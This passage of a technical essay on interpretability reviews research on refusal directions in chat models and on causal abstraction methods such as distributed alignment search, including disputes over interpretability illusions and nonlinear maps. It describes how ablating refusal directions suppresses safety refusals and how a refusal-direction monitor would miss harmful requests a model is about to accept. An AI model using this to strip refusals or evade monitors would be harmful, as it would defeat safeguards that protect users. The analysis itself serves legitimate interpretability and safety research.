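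The similarity is less striking because most of the reported pushes were strong enough to make the models refuse almost everything. When two directions both produce refusals close to 100% of the time, their refusal rates can't differ much. Weaker pushes gave broadly similar results, though the effect of some non-safety directions grew more gradually. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left the refusal rates of one model, Qwen, close to their starting value of 50%.

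The content of the models' refusals varied by direction, which counting refusals wouldn't show. Pushing a model along the direction for questions that treat it as a person produced refusals emphasizing that it wasn't human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and other directions produced moral judgments, professional disclaimers or safety warnings.

Removing directions gave less uniform results. Ablating the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but four non-safety kinds of refusal still occurred at rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so that direction is not necessary for every refusal. On a mixed set of requests, ablating most single directions stopped only a small share of refusals, while ablating one computed from all 11 kinds together stopped most of them. Ablating the safety direction also stopped few refusals on this set, which is hard to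 reconcile with its strong effect on safety refusals, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

A shared component would explain why addition and removal give different results. Suppose two refusal directions each consist of a common part c and a part of their own, u₁ or u₂, where all three parts have length 1 and are perpendicular:

d₁ = (c + u₁)/√2

d₂ = (c + u₂)/√2

Their cosine similarity is 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues report. A push of length 1 along either one moves the activation about 0.71 along c, so if the model refuses whenever c is large, both pushes work. Now take a request that produces the activation 2c and ablate d₁:

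2c − (2c·d₁)d₁ = 2c − (c + u₁) = c − u₁

Half of the common part, c, is left, so whether the model still refuses depends on how much of c refusal requires. A direction computed from many kinds of refusal lies closer to c because the parts specific to each kind partly cancel.

Joad and colleagues found similar structure with sparse autoencoders. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a longer list of features was tied to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. The evidence for the core is the overlap between the lists of features most associated with each kind of refusal. For most kinds, a few features from that kind's list could rebuild the original refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97. This doesn't show that the kinds share features, because each direction was rebuilt from its own list.

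It is less clear what the core represents. The language model that named the features sometimes described the same feature as being about harm in one dataset and about missing abilities in another. Such a feature might represent something both kinds of request share, or several unrelated things.

### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for sets of directions that control refusal. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones with up to five perpendicular edges. Every direction inside such a cone should control refusal, but control weakened as they added dimensions to the cone, especially in smaller models.

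A cone of this kind doesn't by itself imply several refusal variables. Suppose that later layers read refusal from one direction, g, which is spread evenly over five perpendicular axes:

g = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5

Each axis has a dot product of about 0.45 with g, so pushing along any axis, or any mixture of the axes with non-negative weights, raises the refusal score. This network therefore has a five-dimensional cone of directions that induce refusal, even though it has only one refusal variable.

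Removing a direction is a harder test than adding one. If an activation lies along g, ablating one axis leaves 80% of its projection on g, so the ablation would stop a refusal only if refusing required more than 80% of the usual signal. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating individual directions throughout their cones also suppressed refusal, which is better evidence of complex structure than the effect of adding them.

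Wollschläger and colleagues then asked whether perpendicular directions affect each other. Suppose an activation is (2, 1, 10) and the next layer adds the first number to the second, giving (2, 3, 10). If someone ablates the first axis before that layer, the result is (0, 1, 10) instead. The activation's cosine similarity with the second axis after the layer is then 0.10 rather than 0.28, even though the two axes are perpendicular. In a real model, they found that ablating one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, and vice versa.

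They therefore propose a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged in every layer considered. They found several refusal directions that nearly met this condition. Each affected refusals more than a random direction did, although the effect weakened as they looked for more. Ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one.

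Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms produce refusals. This is plausible, but their condition tests only whether ablating one direction changes the other's presence in the activations. Two directions could meet this condition and still feed into the same later computation. The larger effect of ablating both could also mean that each ablation removes part of a single distributed signal. The researchers acknowledge that they optimized every direction toward the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully separate mechanisms.

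It is also unclear whether models use all these directions when nobody intervenes. Specially optimized input text can change how strongly activations express one of them, but showing that ordinary refusals depend on that direction would require varying ordinary requests.

### Why different pushes can have the same effect

Many directions can control the same output because later layers don't respond to everything in an activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument with the matrix J, which lists how fast each output score changes with each number in the activation. For a small push v, the change in the outputs is approximately Jv. If another vector v₀ has no effect on them, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

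J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

The vectors v and v + v₀ therefore have the same effect. Suppose a refusal score is the sum of the first two numbers in an activation and ignores the third. Adding either (1, 1, 0) or (2, 0, 5) raises the score by 2, so you couldn't tell from the score alone which one had been added, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.26.

The algebra is sound, but it holds only for small pushes. J also differs from one request to the next, so v₀ is undetectable only if it has no effect on any request. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not show experimentally that real models have such directions. They took steering vectors for traits such as formality and added a perpendicular vector to each, and classifiers judged the resulting texts about equally formal. But in Qwen, the added vector changed the model's output scores about as much as the steering vector did (118 and 113 for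 truthfulness).

They also note that adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length is a change √2 times as large as adding the perpendicular one. That difference in size alone predicts that adding would change the scores 0.71 times as much as replacing, and the ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. The experiments therefore show that a coarse measure of behavior can miss large differences between steering vectors. This is a weaker result than exact equivalence, but it is still a problem for steering tests.

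*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied a different kind of refusal. When asked about events after its training data ends, Qwen3-1.7B sometimes says it doesn't know and sometimes invents an answer. Kazei derived one refusal direction from a probe that predicts which will happen, and another from an SAE feature. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. Yet steering strongly enough along either one made all 30 replies that had previously been invented answers start like refusals, usually with "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff".

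Only about a third of those replies became refusals. The others began with the hedge and then answered anyway. Kazei also started the reply with the usual opening words without changing the activations, and again about a third became refusals. This suggests that both directions work by selecting the opening, after which the model continues as it would after any such beginning. With 30 questions, however, an observed rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 48%, so the effects may differ even though this experiment could not distinguish them.

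Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers, while at least 93% of originally correct answers stayed correct. The directions thus affected whether the model attempted an answer much more than whether it could answer correctly. Random directions of the same length had no comparable effect at moderate strengths.

The directions that best predicted refusals were not the best at causing them. One version of the probe separated refusals from invented answers as well as any other, but had the weakest effect when Kazei pushed along it. An SAE feature associated with apologies was active on 97% of refusals, yet pushing along it never made a reply open with an apology. By contrast, the feature for the usual opening word needed a push only about half as strong as the main probe direction did.

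In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied steering vectors for safety refusals in two models. They compared the difference in means with vectors obtained by two training methods and found cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 between the vectors. For each vector, they identified the connections in later layers that carried its effect on the model's choice of words.

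About a tenth of the connections were enough to reproduce at least 85% of the effect. The sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and the connections found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another. A random set twice as large reproduced less than 10%. Vectors that look different can therefore act through mostly the same connections.

Cheng and colleagues also studied attention, the mechanism by which a language model selects earlier tokens and copies information from them to later ones. The push lost only about 9% of its effect on average when they prevented it from changing which tokens the model copied from, but 64% when they prevented it from changing what information was copied. This suggests that the push acts on attention mostly by changing the copied information. The words most closely associated with that information related to both refusal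 and harm, which suggests that these vectors mix the two concepts.

This is strong evidence of a common route, but only for an artificial push. The researchers compared the same request with and without the push, and looked only at the layer where they applied it and later layers, so the comparison doesn't show what leads the unmodified model to refuse. They also studied only refusal. If a vector for politeness used most of the same connections, we would learn less from the overlap about refusal in particular.

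### Three variables that pass the same tests

A simple model shows why necessity and sufficiency don't identify a variable. Suppose a chat model judges whether a request is harmful, decides whether to refuse, and then chooses its opening words. It decides to refuse if the request is harmful or if it lacks the information to answer. The variables are "harm", "refuse" and "opening", and each is either 1 or 0. Switching any of them on makes the model start refusing a harmless request, and switching any of them off stops it from opening with a refusal to a harmful one. Other measurements separate them:

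| Variable changed | Refusal for missing information, variable set to 0 | Harmless request, variable set to 1 | Answer to "Could this cause harm?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Continues | Full refusal | Changes |
| Refuse | Stops | Full refusal | Stays the same |
| Opening | Loses its usual opening | Refusal opening, then possibly an answer | Stays the same |

Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction behaves like the "harm" variable, and the directions that Kazei studied behave like "opening". The safety direction in Joad and colleagues' experiments doesn't clearly match any row. They computed it from activations near the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect the coming refusal, yet removing it left many refusals that were made for reasons other than safety. A mixture of a general refusal signal and something specific to safety would explain this better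 than any one of the three variables.

Real pushes are also less precise than switching a variable from 0 to 1. A large push can produce activations that no request would, and a network's response to those may be weak evidence of how it handles normal input. Ablation has a similar drawback, because it sets a component to zero even if harmless requests normally give it some other value. If the component is usually 5 for harmful requests and 3 for harmless ones, setting it to 0 produces a value that neither kind of request normally has, instead of making a harmful request look harmless.

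### What the single-direction view gets right

The practical part of Arditi and colleagues' claim has held up well. Wollschläger and colleagues, Joad and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues all found that a difference in means could control refusals in other chat models. The calculation doesn't guarantee such control, because a model need not use a direction that can be read from its activations.

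Unlike a list of 11 separate directions, the single-direction view also captures the fact that refusals for different reasons share features. One direction computed from a mixture of these refusals affects most kinds of refusal. A model may well have many reasons for refusing but only a few ways of turning them into a reply. If so, a single direction would summarize that last stage well but not the stages before it.

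The refusal direction's name matters most when people use the direction to monitor a model. Zhao and colleagues found that, just before the reply, a model represents harmful requests it is about to accept much like harmless ones. A safety monitor most needs to catch these requests, but they would produce a low reading, and someone who takes the direction for a measure of harm would conclude that they are safe.

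## Causal abstraction: testing a whole set of counterfactuals

Steering and ablation test one or two predictions about a direction. In the refusal experiments, variables for harm, refusing and the opening words could all pass those tests, and researchers needed further measurements to tell them apart. Causal abstraction turns such measurements into a systematic test. Researchers write their hypothesis as a small program and decide which part of the activations should hold each variable. They then check whether changes to the network have the same effects as the matching changes to the program.

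### Moving a sum from one input to another

Suppose a network takes three numbers and answers whether a + b is greater than c. One hypothesis is that it adds first and then compares:

S = a + b

answer = "yes" if S > c, otherwise "no"

This is a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Intervening on S means replacing its rule with a fixed value and computing the other variables as usual.

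The network could give the same answers without ever adding a and b, for example by computing c − a and checking whether b is larger. The two programs agree on every input, so the network's answers alone can't show which one it follows, but an intervention can.

If the base input is (2, 3, 6) and the source input is (6, 1, 9), the answer to both is "no", because 2 + 3 = 5 is less than 6 and 6 + 1 = 7 is less than 9. When the adding program runs on the base input with the sum from the source, it compares 7 with 6 and answers "yes". When the subtracting program runs on the base input with c − a = 3 from the source, it compares b = 3 with 3 and answers "no".

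To try this on the network, suppose one of its layers produces two numbers that each mix the sum with c:

x = (0.6S − 0.8c, 0.8S + 0.6c)

The network answers "yes" if 1.4x₁ + 0.2x₂ is positive. That expression equals S − c, so its answers are always right. The base input produces (−1.8, 7.6) and the source produces (−3, 11). Copying either number alone from the source leaves the answer at "no", because neither number holds the sum by itself. But the projection onto r = (0.6, 0.8) is exactly S. Replacing only that projection gives

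x′ = (−1.8, 7.6) + (7 − 5) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.6, 9.2)

Now 1.4 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × 9.2 = 1, so the network outputs "yes", as the adding program predicts. Researchers call this replacement an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The alignment map is the rule that matches S with the projection onto r.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

One successful swap proves little, so researchers repeat it with many pairs of inputs and compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

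IIA = (swaps after which the network's answer matches the program's) / (all swaps)

The table compares the network above with one that stores only *a* where the researcher expects the sum, and adds *b* later.

| Base | Source | Program with the source's sum | Network that stores a + b | Network that stores only a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 6) | (6, 1, 9) | 7 > 6, yes | yes | 6 + 3 > 6, yes |
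| (2, 3, 4) | (1, 1, 1) | 2 > 4, no | no | 1 + 3 > 4, no |
| (4, 4, 6) | (1, 6, 9) | 7 > 6, yes | yes | 1 + 4 > 6, no |
| (1, 6, 5) | (3, 1, 2) | 4 > 5, no | no | 3 + 6 > 5, yes |

The network that stores the sum scores 100%, and the other scores 50%. Both would have scored 100% on the first two pairs alone, so the test can distinguish the networks only if it includes pairs for which rival hypotheses predict different answers. A score also needs a baseline, because a swap that does nothing scores 50% if the program predicts no change for half the pairs.

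Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, explain that a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the program and the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Lᵢ is the network after an intervention i, and H_ω(i) is the program after the matching intervention. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the program. For the program to be a causal abstraction of the network, running the altered network and then translating must give the same result as running the altered program. In practice, researchers test a sample of interventions, and scores of 100% are uncommon.

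### Searching for the subspace

In the toy network we knew which direction held the sum. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed a way to find it in real networks, called distributed alignment search (DAS), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a causal model, and the number of dimensions each variable should occupy.
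2. Start with a rotation of the activation space that gives each variable its own set of axes. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, a further set of axes holds everything irrelevant to the hypothesis.
3. For many pairs of inputs, rotate both activations, swap the coordinates of one variable, rotate back, and let the network finish.
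4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the network's answers match the causal model's predictions. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure the IIA on new pairs.

A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), called Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

One of the first tests used a task from psychology. The network takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, is also the relation in the second. The hypothesis has one variable for each pair's relation. Someone building such a network by hand could store the first relation in two neurons, max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are both zero exactly when the objects match. In the trained network, the researchers found no set of neurons that matched either variable, but they found a perfect match after rotating the activations.

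They also found a perfect match for lexical entailment, such as the relation between "poodle" and "dog", but they could split that subspace into parts that encoded the identities of the words. The same thing can happen with addition. If a layer stores a and b separately, swapping both also transfers their sum, so "a + b" scores 100% even though the network hasn't added them yet. The original paper therefore recommends testing the parts of a subspace too. The equality subspace didn't split this way, which makes it much better evidence that the network had computed the relation.

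### A direction that creates its own effect

DAS searches for whatever rotation produces the predicted answers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that DAS can find a direction that changes the output through a path the network doesn't normally use.

Their argument needs only two dimensions. Suppose a feature f is either 1 or −1, and reaches the output by a route that bypasses the layer we are studying. The layer's first number is also f, but nothing later reads it. Its second number is 0 for every input, but later layers would respond if it changed. The output is

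f + 2x₂

The base input has f = −1 and produces the activation (−1, 0), and the source has f = 1 and produces (1, 0). Swapping the whole activation leaves the output at −1, because it changes only the first number, which doesn't affect the output. Swapping only the projection onto (1, 1)/√2 does change the output. The two projections differ by √2, so the swap adds (1, 1) to the base activation and produces (0, 1). The output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, as if f had changed.

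In ordinary use, the first number differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, while the second can affect the output but doesn't differ between the inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant, and regard their combination as an interpretability illusion.

They looked for the same pattern in GPT-2. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found that certain components detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and that others use this to pick the right name. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that held this position. They searched the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output, and the inside of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that had seemed to contribute little. At least three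 quarters of the dimensions inside that MLP have no effect on its output, so it has many disconnected directions.

Each swap came from a sentence with the names in the other order, so a successful swap should make GPT-2 prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much of GPT-2's preference for the right name disappeared. At 100% the preference is gone on average, and above 100% it reverses.

| What they swapped | Preference lost | Answers changed as predicted |
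|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that cannot affect the output by itself. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without such a part, and Makelov and colleagues present it as genuine.

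### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a bad test because a good direction can fail it.

Their example is a network with the activation (x, 0, x) and an output of twice the second number plus the third. Both sides treat the third number as carrying the signal. Removing the disconnected part of that number's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves the shorter vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

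This example doesn't work because the swap formula requires a direction of length 1, and the remainder has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling the remainder to make the loss worse, but it brings the output back to 5. The dormant combination also passes because its remainder lies along the same line, so the check can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network.

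The addition network supports their objection better. The direction r holds exactly the sum, but the network reads only 1.4x₁ + 0.2x₂. Removing the part of r that the network ignores, and rescaling, gives the direction (0.99, 0.14). A swap along this new direction copies the source's whole difference, 7 − 9 = −2, so the network outputs "no" where the adding program predicts "yes". A direction can therefore hold the variable and still fail the check.

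Swapping the whole MLP activation in GPT-2 had no useful effect, whereas swapping the whole layer in the addition network gives the source's answer. This is the more informative result for GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might instead have two real encodings of position that normally cancel. They think this is unlikely because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair.

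Wu and colleagues also object that no one would mistake an IIA of 4% for a success. They routinely see much higher scores, such as about 85% for the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task. They add that the preference measure can mislead. A model whose probability for the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25% has lost about half its preference but behaves the same.

But GPT-2 favors the right name more strongly than that, by about 33 to 1. Losing 46.7% of that preference on the logit scale reduces the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components with effects of this size could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues' own measurements support this. In the layer where the position signal mainly appears, the IIA was about 48% for the combined output of the attention heads (the units that copy information between words), but 0% for each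 head alone. A component can therefore have a low IIA and still contribute to a joint effect.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted directions for factual recall using one pair of facts at a time. A direction fitted this way may match only a trivial program that always returns the source's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones, as for any learned model.

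The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 stores the name position. Wu and colleagues also found a residual-stream direction with an IIA of about 70%, in the same layer. They disagree about whether a dormant path counts as part of the network's mechanism. Studying such a path partly shows how the network would respond to an unusual activation, but explaining why GPT-2 normally writes "Mary" requires identifying the path it normally uses.

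### How any algorithm can fit any network

DAS rotates the activation space, which is a linear operation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without further limits the test becomes trivial. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

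- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Some activation in each layer leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. No two inputs share an activation, so each activation identifies its input and determines the value of every variable in any algorithm. The map rewrites the activation as a list of codes, each of which identifies the input on its own. It assigns one code to each variable at that layer and leaves at least one for everything else.

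A swap then produces a list with some entries from the source and the rest from the base. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map can translate it back into any activation not already in use. The map is built to use one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Such an activation is always available because there are only countably many mixtures but uncountably many activations for each answer.

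For our base and source inputs, a map built for the adding program would translate the mixture into an activation that produces "yes", while a map built for the subtracting program would translate it into one that produces "no". Both programs would get a perfect score on the same network because the maps do the computing.

A rotation can't do this. The swapped activation is always the base activation plus a projection of the difference between source and base, so it can't be chosen separately for each pair.

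### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could learn one. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and returned to the task about matching relations. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the two relations were no longer separately available there. The nonlinear map gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer. The most complex map still achieved an IIA above 80% on an untrained network.

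They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task with two names. They could align the algorithm with every model, including the two smallest, which never learned the task. In the main experiment, alignment was perfect even for models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but the largest map reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

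One hypothesis for the matching task was that the network stores the first object itself and only later compares it with the second. The theorem guarantees a perfect map for this hypothesis too, but every map the researchers trained stayed at about 50%. With only 1,000 training examples, the nonlinear map reached over 99% on those examples, which suggests that it could memorize a small set but lacked the capacity for the full one.

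In the main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with new names, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. The linear map also scored fairly high on the trained model. The untrained model's perfect scores therefore seem to have depended on the map learning particular names.

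### Explanation as prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. Philosophers had faced a similar problem since Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, a physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger and his coauthors keep a permissive definition, under which a network implements an algorithm if a suitable map exists, but they don't think every such match is a good explanation.

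They illustrate the difference with the matching task. A circuit could store the final answer and whether the first pair match, but never whether the second pair match. Since the answer is "yes" exactly when the two relations agree, we can work out the missing relation from the two stored values. An invertible map can therefore make the circuit look as if it computed both relations, and interventions through this map behave correctly. But changing one relation while keeping the other fixed requires rewriting several of the circuit's rules at once.

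Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a good explanation predicts what a system will do in untested cases. A child who solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing relations should also solve it with arrows, once the child can tell up from down. A language model that compares a price with two limits should still do so when the price is in Turkish lira. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables located with linear maps to help predict how models behaved on such variants.

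This gives researchers a reason to reject the lookup table, which makes no predictions for inputs it doesn't contain. The experiment with new names tests generalization, and the untrained model failed it. But the nonlinear map also passed on the trained model, so we can't use the test to determine whether the linear or the nonlinear description is closer to how that model works.

### Should alignment maps be linear?

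The usual argument for linear maps is that the next layer starts by multiplying the activation by its weights, so it can extract any linearly encoded information in one step. The Pythia results fit this idea, since the linear map improved as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find the pattern suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

Even a linear map can give misleading results. The dormant path appears after an ordinary rotation, which is linear. Sutter and colleagues also sometimes found that a linear map's IIA was higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned some of the task.

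A linear map can also miss a real variable. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found "onion representations", in which the size of a vector encodes a symbol's position. A one-dimensional version would store the digits 7 and 3 as 7.3. A map that separates the digits can change the 7 to a 4 and keep the 3, giving 4.3. A linear map can only rescale the whole number, so it can't change one digit and leave the other alone. DAS would fail here, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the first digit.

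Encodings with several dimensions are less of a problem, because a linear map can capture them even when a single direction can't. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Swapping only the horizontal coordinate between two days usually gives a point off the circle that stands for no day. Swapping both coordinates works, and a rotation can isolate them if the researcher allows two dimensions.

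Some apparent counterexamples may also turn out to be linear. Li and colleagues reported a nonlinear encoding of the board in a model trained on the game Othello, but Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model, although a search limited to linear maps would not find one.

Restricting the search to linear maps is a reasonable default for large language models, because it rules out the lookup table and fits most known cases. But it isn't a general principle, so a failed linear search is weak evidence that a variable is absent. Researchers who allow more flexible maps need stronger controls. They can fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, test it on new names or objects, and use random labels, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes. Arora and colleagues (2024) applied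 the random-label control to causal abstraction.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose sorting interpretability claims by the causal evidence they need. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels:

| Level | Question | Example of a supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do A and B occur together? | A probe can read the concept from this layer |
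| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Swapping this part changes the answers, on average, over the tested inputs |
| Counterfactual | Would changing A have changed B in this case? | For this input, a different value here would have produced "yes" |

Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. For example, the network may not *use* a concept that is *readable*. A successful swap shows that one part of the network can change the output, but not that it is the only part that can, or that the network needs that part.

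Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers overstate their evidence. In about half of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the method supported. Typically, researchers described the result of a swap with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit", or a probe's result with verbs that suggest a causal role. The proportion depends on how strongly one reads such verbs, and Joshi and colleagues present it as a pilot result about language, not as evidence that half the findings are wrong.

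They regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for neural networks. A researcher can run a network twice on the same input, with and without an edit, and get an exact counterfactual for that edit, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. It remains uncertain whether the edit changed the named concept and nothing else.

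Joshi and colleagues treat this as a problem of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if every explanation that fits the available evidence gives it the same value. In the addition example, we can't identify the network's intermediate variable from its answers alone, because adding and subtracting fit them equally well. Linear swaps in the layer we examined rule out c − a, which that layer doesn't contain. They leave two candidates, S and S − c, because a swap along (0.99, 0.14) transfers S − c perfectly. If we allow unrestricted maps, c − a becomes possible again.

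Ambiguity matters more for some purposes than for others. A monitor that only classifies inputs can work with any encoding that keeps the classes linearly separable. Steering a concept requires knowing which subspace it occupies, and editing one piece of knowledge requires isolating its individual coordinates.

More varied data can reduce the ambiguity. Joshi and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder that is trained on pairs of texts to identify what changed between them. They prove that, under the method's assumptions, it recovers the concepts that varied, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't separate them.

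## Several concepts that fit the same data

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented color word to show that two different concepts can fit all the evidence so far. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they imply different colors for emeralds first examined in 2100 or later.

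"Grue" means green if examined before 2100 and otherwise blue, and "bleen" means blue if examined before 2100 and otherwise green. The date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough reason to reject it, because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2100, otherwise bleen". Goodman preferred "green" because people have a long record of making successful predictions with it. That record is about human vocabulary, so it is weaker evidence about which distinctions a neural network makes.

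A probe can learn a concept as contrived as "grue". One such concept applies to true statements without "not" and false statements with it. In a collection of statements without negations, it applies to the same statements as "true", so a probe trained on that collection may learn something close to the contrived concept.

### Causes that are neither too narrow nor too broad

Often one concept is broader than another, and both help predict the output. For such cases, the philosopher Stephen Yablo (1992) proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning its description should include what the effect depends on and nothing more. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The proportional cause is that the triangle is red. "Scarlet" is too specific because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "colored"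 is too broad because the pigeon would have ignored a blue one.

Here is an invented example. A chat model receives 100 harmful requests, 100 that it can't answer because it lacks the information, and 100 ordinary ones. It declines 95, 90 and 2 of them. A researcher could sort the requests in two ways:

| Concept | Declined when it applies | Declined when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 95/100 = 0.95 | (90 + 2)/200 = 0.46 |
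| "To be declined" (harmful or unanswerable) | (95 + 90)/200 = 0.925 | 2/100 = 0.02 |

The concept "harmful" passes a simple test, since the model declines harmful requests about twice as often as others (0.95 versus 0.46). But the other requests include two groups with decline rates of 0.90 and 0.02, and their average of 0.46 describes neither. The concept "to be declined" combines the harmful requests with the group declined at a rate of 0.90, and the difference between 0.95 and 0.90 is small enough to be due to chance.

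The concept "harmful" explains 23% of the variation in refusals, while "to be declined" explains 77.5%. Keeping all three kinds of request separate explains 77.7%, so grouping harmful and unanswerable requests together loses almost no explanatory power. "To be declined" is therefore the more proportional description of what the refusals depend on.

The advantage is easy to miss with a different mix of requests. If there were only one unanswerable request for every 100 ordinary ones, the model would decline 95% of harmful requests and about 3% of the others. "Harmful" would then look nearly perfect, although it would still be wrong about unanswerable requests.

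Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed a procedure for finding such groups, called causal feature learning, in work that began in 2015. It starts from individual inputs instead of a list of concepts, and it puts two inputs in the same group if they have the same effect on the output:

P(output | do(x₁)) = P(output | do(x₂))

Here "do" means that an experimenter sets the input instead of waiting for it to occur. In one simulation, images can contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. Of the two bars, only the horizontal one affects a certain behavior, but a hidden factor produces both the vertical bar and some of the behavior. The images form four groups when sorted by how often the behavior accompanies them, but only two when sorted by how often it occurs after someone draws or erases a bar.

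They also proved that, except in special coincidences, one can get the causal groups by merging the groups found by observation. A researcher can therefore sort recorded data first and then experiment on a few examples from each group. In the chat example, the procedure would merge harmful and unanswerable requests only if the researcher treated 0.95 and 0.90 as equal, so the result depends on how large a difference the researcher ignores. The procedure also groups inputs by their effect on the output, so it could miss a distinction if a network processes harm and missing information separately until its last few layers.

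Proportionality can also lead us to choose a description that is too broad to be useful. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that an account of explanation based on interventions needs effective limits on its variables, because without them it either fails to favor high-level explanations or favors ones that are too broad. For example, the model refuses every request that fits the concept "has whatever property makes this model decline" and no others. That is a cleaner separation than either concept in the table gives, but the concept explains nothing. "To be declined" avoids this problem only because we can recognize harmful and unanswerable requests before the model replies.

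### When the narrower concept is better

Which concept is more proportional depends on the effect we want to explain. Suppose the same model adds a safety warning to 90 of its replies to harmful requests, 3 of its replies to unanswerable ones and 1 of its replies to ordinary ones. The warning rate is 0.90 for harmful requests and 0.02 for all others, whereas it is 0.465 for requests to be declined and 0.01 for all others, so "harmful" is the more proportional concept for explaining warnings. Both concepts could be variables at different stages of one network, as the experiments on harmfulness and refusal directions suggested.

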